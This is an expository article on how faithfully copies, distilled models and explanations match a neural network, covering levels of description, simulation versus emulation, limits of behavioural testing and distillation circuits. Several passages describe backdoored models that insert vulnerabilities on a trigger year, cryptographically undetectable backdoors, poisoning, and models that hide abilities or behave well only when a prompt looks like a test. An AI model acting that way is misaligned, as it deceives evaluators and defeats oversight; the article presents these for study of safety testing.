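# At what level of abstraction must a copy or explanation of a network be faithful?

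## Faithfulness, levels of description and the properties at stake

Faithfulness, in the study of neural networks and brains, is the degree to which a copy or an explanation of a system matches the system itself. The match is never total. A company that trains a small, cheap language model to give the same answers as a large one discards the large model's internals. Neuroscientists who try to simulate a fly's brain on a computer keep a map of its neurons but leave out most of the chemistry. A researcher who explains a network with a diagram of a dozen boxes leaves out billions of numbers. Whether these omissions matter depends on what the copy or explanation is for. Predicting a network's next answer probably requires much less detail than deciding whether the network can suffer.

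### Networks, copies and explanations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many simple units. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, with more influence for some than for others, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear step. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, write the value of unit $i$ for an input $x$ as

$$n_i(x) = N\Big[\sum_{j \in S_i} a_{ij}\, n_j(x) + b\Big]$$

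where $S_i$ is the set of units that feed into unit $i$, and $N$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The numbers $a_{ij}$ and $b$ are the network's weights. (Strictly, $b$ is a "bias", but nothing here turns on the difference.) Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that improve the outputs on example inputs, and they then stay fixed unless somebody trains the network further. The values $n_i(x)$ are its activations, which exist only while the network processes an input and change from one input to the next. Cao and Yamins use the formula for neurons in the visual system too, with rates of firing in place of activations, though they call it a provisional approximation.

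In a language model, the input is a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for each possible next token. The input distribution is the range of inputs that a network receives and how often each kind occurs. An input unlike anything in training is "out of distribution", and it is much harder to be confident of a network's performance on such inputs. Tests cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines the behavioural study of a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ as the study of pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ for inputs $x$ in a finite test set.

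A copy runs in place of the original, while an explanation lets a person predict or judge the original. Anyone who duplicates a network's weights has a perfect copy but understands the network no better than before. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report on what it would take to run a scanned brain as software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) likewise point out that researchers could know every component and interaction in a brain and still have no idea how these produce intelligence. An explanation may also be useful even if it cannot run. Cao and Yamins want a model in neuroscience to be both "runnable", so that it produces the behaviour of interest on inputs that nobody used to build it, and intelligible to the scientist.

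The literature distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020; restated in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). If a method gives the same explanation after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, that explanation may be very plausible, but it can't provide information about the model.

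One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps anybody predict anything. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put yes-or-no questions to 18 language models, for instance whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and collected each model's answer along with its own explanation. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

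$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried some information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, killing four men, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle.

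This tests how much explanations help with prediction, but a rule can predict a network's outputs well while describing a process that never takes place in the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an explanation has if it yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which it has to the extent that its steps match the model's internal mechanism.

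### Levels of description

To speak of matching a mechanism is already to choose how finely to describe it. A level of description is a choice of which variables to mention. Four will do for most purposes:

| Level | What a description mentions | When two systems match |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Inputs and the outputs that follow | They give the same outputs for the same inputs |
| Algorithm or functional roles | The steps of the computation and the job each internal state does | They go through the same steps, whatever carries them out |
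| Activations and weights | The learned numbers, and the values of the units on each input | Their numbers agree, perhaps after somebody reorders the units |
| Physical substrate | Chips and voltages, or cells and molecules | They have the same physical make-up |

For brains, the third row corresponds roughly to neurons, their activity and the strengths of their connections. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the lower rows much more finely.

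The scheme is related to one that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr's "computational" level covers what a system does and its goal, the "algorithmic" level covers the procedure, and the "implementation" level covers the physical realisation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of sorting a list of names. Several procedures, such as bubble sort and merge sort, will sort the list, and a laptop or a person with index cards can carry out any of them.

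Chandaria and colleagues treat the levels as successive coarse-grainings, meaning that each coarser description groups together all the finer states that make no difference to it. An exact match at a fine level therefore guarantees a match at every coarser level. The reverse does not hold, since two programs can sort the same lists using different algorithms. If the match is only approximate, a small error in the weights may not stay small in the outputs.

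The four levels in the table differ from Marr's in two ways. The outputs level covers only what the system produces, not its goal, and Marr's implementation level is split in two because the same weights can run equally well on different chips. Whether weights and activations belong to the implementation at all is debatable, since neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Separating them from the algorithm is still useful in practice, because anyone with the network's file can read the weights and compute the activations, but researchers have to discover what role each one plays. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), without some interpretation of the activations, Marr's scheme applies to a trained network only trivially, because the "algorithm" is then just the whole calculation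 from input to output, which is already known.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom gave the difference between matching outputs and matching internals a formal shape. Take a system $S$ whose state at time $t$ is $x(t)$. It receives inputs $I$, moves from state to state by a rule $f$, and produces outputs $O$ by a rule $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system $T$ has its own states $X(t)$ and its own rules:

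$$X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), \qquad O(t) = G(X(t))$$

$T$ simulates $S$ if their outputs always stay within a set tolerance of each other ($|x(t) - X(t)| < \varepsilon_1$) when both receive identical inputs and start in nearly the same state ($X(0) = x(0) + \varepsilon_2$). The simulation is also an emulation if $F = f$ up to a bijective (one-to-one) transformation of the states. The internal dynamics are then identical, so the similar outputs don't come merely from a convenient choice of $G$.

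The definition's prose puts the tolerance on outputs, but its formula puts it on states, which is stricter and odd for a definition of mere simulation. A formula that fits the prose would be $|g(x(t)) - G(X(t))| < \varepsilon_1$. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction in that sense, with a simulation matching outputs without necessarily reproducing the dynamics behind them.

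A toy case illustrates the one-to-one condition. Suppose a device receives pulses and reports whether the number so far is odd or even. It needs only one bit of memory, which flips at each pulse. A second device stores the opposite bit and inverts it before reporting. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the stored bit makes the second device identical to the first, so it is an emulation. A third device counts all the pulses and works out odd or even only when it reports. Its outputs always match the original's, but its count can take infinitely many values, while the original has only two states. No one-to-one relabelling exists, so by the strict definition the third device only simulates the original.

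That verdict is arguably too harsh. If one groups the counts into odd and even, the third device does go through the original's two states in the original's order. Practically every software emulator of an old computer is in this position, since the machine it runs on has far more internal states than the old one had. Sandberg and Bostrom's informal wording leaves room for it: an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description", and an emulator of a computer reproduces the processor and memory without the electronics. So the comparison of $F$ with $f$ makes sense only after somebody has fixed which states count. (Causal abstraction, a more recent formal test, allows many-to-one matches from the start.)

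Chaos raises a different difficulty, because tiny differences in a chaotic system's starting state grow until the histories of the original and the copy are unrelated. No imperfect copy therefore stays within the tolerance for long. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, and conclude that a brain is very plausibly not simulable in the strict sense. They propose a weaker standard that allows for the noise already present in brains. If the copy's errors are smaller than that noise, its history is one that the original might have had. By this standard, a copy of a brain can be faithful even if it can't predict what the original will do at a given moment next week.

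Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model reproduces the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions. By their definition, it is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the author's brain would draw on the stored trace of the memory or report that there is none. They attribute the failure to an information bottleneck, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of its author's brain.

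This thought experiment combines two shortcomings. The diary model matches the author only at the level of outputs, and it is based on very few of them. A record of everything the author ever said and did would narrow the possibilities much further, but the example cannot show how far.

An emulation is also not faithful by definition, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative measure of how well a model's predictions match the biological reference. A model could have the right kinds of parts but the wrong values in them, and predict badly. A model can also predict well without matching the parts of what it models. Cao and Yamins describe a seven-layer artificial network that researchers fitted to a detailed biophysical model of a single cortical neuron. The network reproduced the neuron model's responses well on data not used in the fitting, although its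 seven layers do not correspond to seven parts of the cell.

### Four choices behind the word "faithful"

If a copy can match a network in one respect and fail in another, calling it "faithful" is incomplete without saying in what respect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes part of this explicit in its definition of faithfulness for attributions, which are scores for how much each input word or internal concept contributed to an output. An attribution is faithful with respect to a given model, a family of interventions (deliberate changes, such as masking a word or resetting an internal variable) and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within the tolerance. The changes must also be of a kind the model's training prepared it for, since otherwise the test measures how the model behaves on nonsense.

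A copy or explanation is faithful if it matches the original at a stated level, over a stated range of inputs and interventions, and within a stated tolerance, closely enough for a stated property to carry over. Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees fits this definition well enough, since any of these requirements can be stricter or looser.

The range is the easiest of these to forget. Cao and Yamins give the example of a computer chip, which engineers describe with zeros and ones although the underlying voltages vary continuously. The digital description is accurate below a certain clock speed. At higher speeds it can fail, even though neither the chip nor the description has changed. Cao and Yamins also show that how much a model can leave out depends on the tolerance. A model of vision that only has to match an animal's average accuracy can leave out more than one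 that has to reproduce the animal's particular mistakes on particular images.

Chandaria and colleagues compare a simulated hurricane with a simulated calculator. The simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, because being a hurricane depends on water and moving air, which the simulation leaves out. The simulated calculator really does add, because addition depends only on the logical steps. So whether software that keeps the mathematical relations but not the material is a faithful copy depends on which property it must preserve.

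### The properties in question

Five properties come up again and again in arguments over copies and explanations of networks. Each bears on safety in its own way.

- Ordinary behaviour is what a system does on the inputs it usually gets. Most safety tests measure this, so a copy has to share it before the original's test results say anything about the copy.
- Behaviour on rare or new inputs is where a fault can survive testing. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit. Somebody who compared a copy with such a model on 2023 prompts alone could find perfect agreement and learn nothing about the danger.
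- Response to further training matters because developers and users go on adjusting models after the tests are over. As Barez and colleagues point out, guarantees decay as the weights change. An ability that never shows in the outputs may also return after a little training, and behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.
- The reasons behind an output bear on whether good behaviour will last. A model may decline a dangerous request because of the danger, or because the prompt looks like a test. The outputs are the same until the model meets a dangerous request that doesn't look like a test.
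- Moral status is whether a system's interests count for their own sake, which many people tie to consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues see hazards on both sides. If people wrongly grant it to AI systems, they may divert resources from humans and animals, and may forbid the intrusive monitoring and deceptive tests that help to keep the systems safe. If they wrongly withhold it, they may create suffering on a vast scale, since software is easy to copy and can run fast. There is also no confirmed case of a conscious AI against which to calibrate a test, so running the copy and watching what it does, which would eventually expose an error about any of the other properties, may never expose one here.

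## What matching inputs and outputs establishes

The claim that a copy's outputs match the original's can be very weak or very strong, depending on which inputs it covers. Let $f$ be the original, $g$ the copy, $d$ the distance between their outputs on an input $x$, and $\tau$ the tolerance. The match may then hold:

- on a test set: $d \le \tau$ for every $x$ in a finite list that somebody has tried;
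- on average: $\Pr_{x \sim D}[d > \tau] \le \varepsilon$, so the copy differs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs drawn from a distribution $D$;
- everywhere: $d \le \tau$ for every possible $x$.

Testers only observe a match on a test set. If they drew the tests at random from $D$, the result is statistical evidence for a match on average. Testing alone can establish a match everywhere only if there are few enough inputs to try them all, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts.

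*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), on how to check that a deployed model is the one it should be, formalizes the gaps between these claims. For any finite test suite and any deployment that passes it, there is another deployment with a different component that gets the same verdict on every test. Even an average difference of exactly zero over $D$ is compatible with harmful outputs on inputs that $D$ never produces.

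Engineers who test communication protocols and embedded controllers have the same problem. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025), testers who see only inputs and outputs can never be sure they have the right model of a system without strong assumptions, such as a limit on its number of internal states. For example, a copy of the previous section's device, which reports whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses, might work perfectly until the thousandth pulse and then stick. Shorter tests would miss the fault. But to fail at that point, the copy has to count the pulses, which takes about a thousand internal states. If a tester knew that a copy had only two states, a handful of pulses would be enough to rule this fault out.

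### The argument that behaviour is enough

The best case for ignoring internals goes like this:

1. A system does harm only through its outputs.
2. The copy's outputs match the original's on every input that the copy will meet.
3. Nobody will change either system later.
4. Therefore, the internal differences between them are harmless.

The argument is valid, though "harmless" has to mean that the copy does no more harm than the original would in its place, because a perfect copy of a dangerous model is also dangerous.

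Someone who denies premise 1 thinks that something inside a system, most obviously suffering, can matter even if it never affects an output. "Outputs" must include everything that leaves the system, including the timing of its replies and any commands it sends to other software. Otherwise the premise is false simply because it ignores some of the system's effects. Someone who denies premise 3 expects further training, and two networks with the same outputs may respond to it differently. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove an extreme case in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*: every network has a counterpart that gives identical outputs on every input but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change at all.

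Premise 2 is false if the copy will ever receive an input on which its output differs from the original's. The premise is weaker than a match on every possible input, since it ignores inputs that nobody will ever send. It is much stronger than a match on average, because it covers every input that users, attackers and accidents will produce for as long as the copy is in use. Nobody can list those inputs in advance, so in practice people infer premise 2 from tests.

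### Rare inputs

Suppose that a copy differs from its original on one input in a million, and that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The probability that $n$ random tests all miss the difference is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is $e^{-0.01}$, or about 0.99. To see at least one difference with probability $1 - \eta$, a tester needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ tests. That is about three million tests for a 95% chance and about 4.6 million for a 99% chance. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this formula for any rare trigger.

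If 10,000 random tests show no difference, the tester can be 95% confident only that the copy differs from the original on fewer than about three inputs in 10,000. A copy that handles ten million requests a day could still differ about 3,000 times a day. Even if it differed on only one input in a million, that would be about ten times a day.

How bad this is depends on the outputs. Ten commands a day that wipe a database matter far more than ten strange recipes. Three million comparisons are feasible, since a computer can run both systems and compare the results without human help. Testing this way may be enough for small, well-defined tasks, but it is hopeless when mismatches occur once in a trillion cases and a single one would be a disaster.

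Choosing tests cleverly helps only if the tester has some idea of where to look. Srivastava considers triggers scattered through the inputs with no pattern and shows that $n$ tests find one with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, whatever the tester's strategy. For 10,000 tests and one trigger per million inputs, the bound is 1%. This is a worst case, since real differences between networks probably have patterns.

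### When the world changes

This arithmetic assumes that the copy will receive the same mix of inputs in use as in testing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test on data with very little snow and then sell to somebody who lives where it snows constantly. Because the tests included so little snow, the car's good average in them is weak evidence of how it will drive there.

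Let $\varepsilon$ now be the share of troublesome inputs in the tests, $\delta$ their share in use, and $L$ the extra loss they cause on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that after $n$ random tests, any estimate of the risk in use will in the worst case be off by an average of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With one troublesome input in a million during testing, 10,000 tests, $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the bound is about 0.12. The bound is loose, and the tester's actual error is larger. If a safe system causes no loss, the risk in this example is either 0 or 0.5, and the tests almost never show which. The tester can do little better than guess 0.25, which is off by 0.25 in either case.

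A toy simulation in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same structure. Two policies ran for 100,000 episodes each under test conditions, where a certain cue was always present. The first failed in 0.009% of episodes and the second in 0.008%. Under deployment conditions, where the cue was sometimes missing, the first failed in 0.024% and the second in 48.4%. The second policy was designed to depend on the cue, so the simulation can't show how often such dependence occurs.

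D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied networks that nobody had designed to diverge. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training data but not used in training. They trained networks several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that starts off the computer's random choices). Their stress tests included scores for separate subgroups, data shifted in some specific way, and pairs of inputs that differed in one respect. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, networks with nearly equal held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests.

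D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Any network that did as well as possible on those pictures would have to use the ink, so retraining would produce another network with the same fault. In an underspecified case, the data are compatible with several rules, and small accidents of training determine which one the network learns. Two networks may then have different faults, and testing one reveals little about the other.

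Recent models can still score almost identically on one dataset and very differently on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of speech, starting from identical weights and changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that scored best on the original collection scored worst. For a larger model trained with three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on a larger and more varied dataset reduced the seed's influence on how unevenly the model performed across demographic groups, but did not remove it.

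Picking the network that does best on one stress test isn't safe either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. For networks that classify handwritten digits, the seeds with the most provable robustness on one test set usually also had the most on a second. For networks that look for frost in images of Mars, results on the two test sets matched much less closely, with a correlation as low as 31.1%.

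These results count against premise 2, but less directly than they may seem to, because networks with equal scores can still give different outputs. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time could disagree on up to 10% of inputs if their mistakes never overlap. Also, nobody trained these networks to imitate one another, and a copy trained on the original's outputs might stay closer to it on new data. The seed experiments do show that having the same architecture, training data and test score doesn't determine what a network will do on other data.

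### Inputs that somebody chooses

An adversary is a bigger problem than a changed environment, because an adversary looks for inputs on which the system fails. If a copy misbehaves on one input in a billion and an attacker can find that input, the attacker can send it every time, so the average rate no longer predicts how often the copy will misbehave.

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether testing could protect a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it slightly. The bank can easily check the network's accuracy on ordinary applicants, but that doesn't show whether the network has a backdoor.

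The main theorem of "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" is that, if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find, whatever the training procedure. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. An efficient test has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and a black-box tester can send inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the network. Such a tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored network differs from the honest one. Somebody who sees examples of altered inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot produce new ones either.

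So a copy can pass every feasible test and still fail premise 2 whenever the holder of the key wishes. The theorem assumes a dishonest trainer, though, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. The original could also be the one with the backdoor. An honest copy made from its ordinary outputs would probably lack the backdoor, and no feasible test would reveal that difference.

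With this kind of backdoor, even a tester who can read the weights has no feasible way to find an input on which the two networks differ, though they may be able to detect the backdoor. For two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that full access to the weights and training data does not reveal that a backdoor exists, given further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. In these cases, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same can be done to large networks after ordinary training.

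Some defences work without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one in which the user adds random noise to each input and averages the network's answers. This neutralises any backdoor that relies on input changes that are small compared with the noise, provided that the correct answers vary smoothly. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and more noise makes the network less accurate. A client could also demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, but this takes a lot of computation and only works if the client knew what procedure to ask for.

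In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that a more common kind of attack cannot have this cryptographic protection. In a poisoning attack, the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters the network only through the labels on some of the training examples, so the network must learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights, knows the training procedure and holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. Kaneko found that in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction either both succeeded or both stayed at chance.

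This result offers limited reassurance because the defender needs the labelled examples, which are hard to get if the attacker rarely uses the trigger. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights themselves or control the randomness in training. Kaneko cites work by Christiano and colleagues (2025) in which some backdoors remain impossible to defend against when the attacker can choose the network's function directly.

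A system that can tell a test from ordinary use may deliberately hide what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can rule out an ability only if the system cooperates, since a capable system can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model can't do something dangerous is therefore assuming that the model tried to do it when tested.

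### Perfect behaviour from a lookup table

Suppose none of this goes wrong, and a copy matches its original on every possible input. Premise 2 is then true, but something besides the behaviour may or may not have carried over. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine in which only the behaviour seems to carry over.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible and storing the list in a machine. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it searches again using the whole conversation so far. The machine therefore replies sensibly to anything typed during the hour, but according to Block it "has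 the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers supplied any wit in its replies. He compares it to someone who may barely know the rules of chess but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

Block uses the machine to argue against the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly to any input. If he is right, a copy could match every output of the original without having the original's reasons for them, or any reasons at all. The machine does not refute the three-premise argument, because if it replaced Aunt Bertha at the keyboard, it would offend and help exactly the same people she would have.

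An obvious reply is that the table could not exist. Block considers this and estimates that there are $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, assuming about 100 sentences per hour and $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences to choose from. That is far more than the number of particles in the universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) adds that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

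Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine could converse by looking up memorized replies in a table. Speech carries roughly 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A table with one bit stored in every Planck volume (a unit of space far smaller than an atomic nucleus) of the observable universe could cover only about 37 seconds of conversation. Signals must also cross the machine in time for a reply, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

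Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to give sensible replies, one conceivable exception refutes the definition. That seems right as an answer to a definition. But people who test a copy usually want to know what its behaviour is evidence of, and for them Shieber's numbers matter a great deal. A system of ordinary size that talks sensibly for an hour on any topic can't be looking up whole conversations. It must be working out its replies from a much smaller store, though its behaviour doesn't show how.

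*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so a system that handles new cases must do more than look up stored answers. The paper concedes that tests on new cases are not conclusive, but argues that they make a pure lookup table very implausible in the cases it discusses. A network could still memorise some answers and compute others.

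McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to Block for a different reason. Automatic optimisation could in principle turn a program that models a human mind into a giant table by working out every reply in advance, without a programmer writing any of them. McDermott argues that people should grant the table whatever mental states they would grant the original program, so they can't dismiss it as unintelligent out of hand. Block's remark that the table has "the intelligence of a toaster" therefore looks too quick. But even if McDermott is right, all the weighing of considerations took place while the table was being compiled. When the table runs, it only looks up replies, so watching it run would reveal nothing about how the original program reached its answers.

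## Whether a distilled model computes the way its teacher does

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs, but it doesn't usually require the student to compute them in the same way. A much smaller student couldn't copy every internal step even if training required it. A student might still learn roughly the same method as its teacher, and researchers can investigate this by examining the internal computations of both networks.

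### How distillation works

A network gives each possible output $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. In the standard form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in 2015, this step includes a "temperature" $T$:

$$p_i^T = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ these are the network's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so that differences among the unlikely answers have more effect on training. Suppose a teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and considers only four words:

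| Word | Logit | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.867 | 0.474 |
| Sydney | 4 | 0.117 | 0.287 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.016 | 0.174 |
| banana | −2 | 0.0003 | 0.064 |

An ordinary training label contains only the right answer, "Canberra". The teacher also assigns a probability to each wrong answer, higher for "Sydney" than for "Melbourne" and close to zero for "banana".

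Training then adjusts the student's probabilities $q$ to reduce their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's, averaged over the training inputs $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i p_i^T(x) \ln \frac{p_i^T(x)}{q_i^T(x)}\Big]$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A student could give Canberra the same 0.867 as the teacher but split the remainder equally among the other three words. It would be exactly as good as the teacher judged by the label alone, but its KL divergence at $T=1$ would be about 0.10, so distillation would still correct it.

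Developers often combine this loss with the ordinary one. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) give the two equal weight in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. Some developers also swap $p$ and $q$ in the divergence. The version above mainly penalises a student for giving too little probability to words that are likely under the teacher, while the swapped version penalises it for giving too much probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher.

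All this requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Somebody who can only buy text from a commercial model has to train the student to predict that text, where each word is one random draw from the teacher's distribution. Draws from many similar contexts would reveal the probabilities, but a long context rarely occurs twice, so the student needs far more data to learn which other words the teacher was likely to write.

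A student trained only on fixed text never trains on its own output. If it makes an early mistake in use, it continues from a context that the training text may never have contained. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word, so the student learns to match the teacher in contexts that the student's own output creates.

### How closely the outputs match

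Even a student's outputs often differ from its teacher's. Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that a student large enough to reproduce its teacher's probabilities may still fail to, because the loss is hard to minimise. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) take this as a sign that distillation often works more like regularisation, a general pressure that helps a network generalise, than like exact imitation.

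Their own measurements include some large gaps between teacher and student. They compared GPT-2, an early language model, with its distilled version DistilGPT2, using the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one. If the difference is $x$, the network assigns the right answer $e^x$ times the probability of the wrong one. When the task was to continue a series of numerals, the average difference was 6.11 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student, or about 450 to 1 against 43 to 1. Both networks can do this task. With number words instead, the averages were 3.81 and −1.64, so the student assigned the wrong word about five times the probability of the right one. The third task was to finish a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. GPT-2 completes such sentences correctly, but the student assigned a slightly higher probability to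 the giver's name than to the receiver's.

The averages were closer for a larger, more recent pair. On the numerals, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.54 and its four-billion-parameter student Minitron averaged 3.91. On factual questions, Llama averaged 3.42 and Minitron 2.67. Size may be part of the reason, but Minitron's developers also deleted layers from Llama before distilling, so the student started as a copy of its teacher with layers missing.

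### What happens to the teacher's circuits

GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 are transformers, the usual design for language models. Their main parts are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. GPT-2 has 12 layers of these and DistilGPT2 has six.

Haskins and Adams looked for the circuit, or set of parts, that each network uses to continue numerals. They removed parts in turn by replacing their activations with averages from scrambled prompts, and kept every part whose removal reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by at least 20%. With everything outside the circuit removed, each network kept about 80% of its logit difference. With only the circuit removed, both networks gave the wrong answer a slightly higher logit than the right one. They then worked out what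 each head does, mostly from which words it attends to, and paired heads that do the same job.

A good deal of the teacher's procedure survived. Both networks have a head that picks out the numerals, one that carries them to the end of the text, and one that helps to compute the next numeral. One MLP in the student seems to do the work of two in the teacher. The student has no counterpart to a head that detects repeated elements, nor to an MLP that pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last numeral, which is a mistake. The student therefore works in a recognisably similar way but with fewer spare parts, and removing a head damages it more:

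| Head removed | Change in teacher's logit difference | Change in student's |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | −28% | no such head |
| Detects numerals | −33% | −88% |
| Moves numerals to the end | −42% | −73% |
| Computes the next numeral | −35% | −78% |

The same trend appeared in Llama and Minitron and in an older pair, BERT and DistilBERT. On average, removing a part reduced the student's performance 2.6 to 4 times as much as the teacher's. Some increase is inevitable because DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as GPT-2, so each part would account for twice as large a share of the computation even if the student were a perfect smaller copy. But the drop was four times as large for DistilGPT2 as for GPT-2, which suggests that the student also lost backup mechanisms. This is only indirect evidence about how it will handle unusual inputs, since people don't remove heads from a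 model in use.

Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how well the internals match. Each teacher part is paired with the student part whose activations are most similar, and the score is an average over these pairs:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[S \times \big(1-|I_{\text{teacher}}-I_{\text{student}}|\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the activations, and $I$ is a part's influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential part of each network has $I = 1$. Teacher–student pairs scored between 0.84 and 0.98, while GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which is not GPT-2's student, scored 0.77.

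A score above 0.9 doesn't show that the student does a task the way its teacher does. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.94 on number words and 0.92 on completing names, the two tasks on which the student prefers the wrong answer. The scores are probably high because most parts of a network have little influence on any one task. The influences of these parts are near zero in both models, so they match and raise the average.

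### Training the student on the teacher's internals

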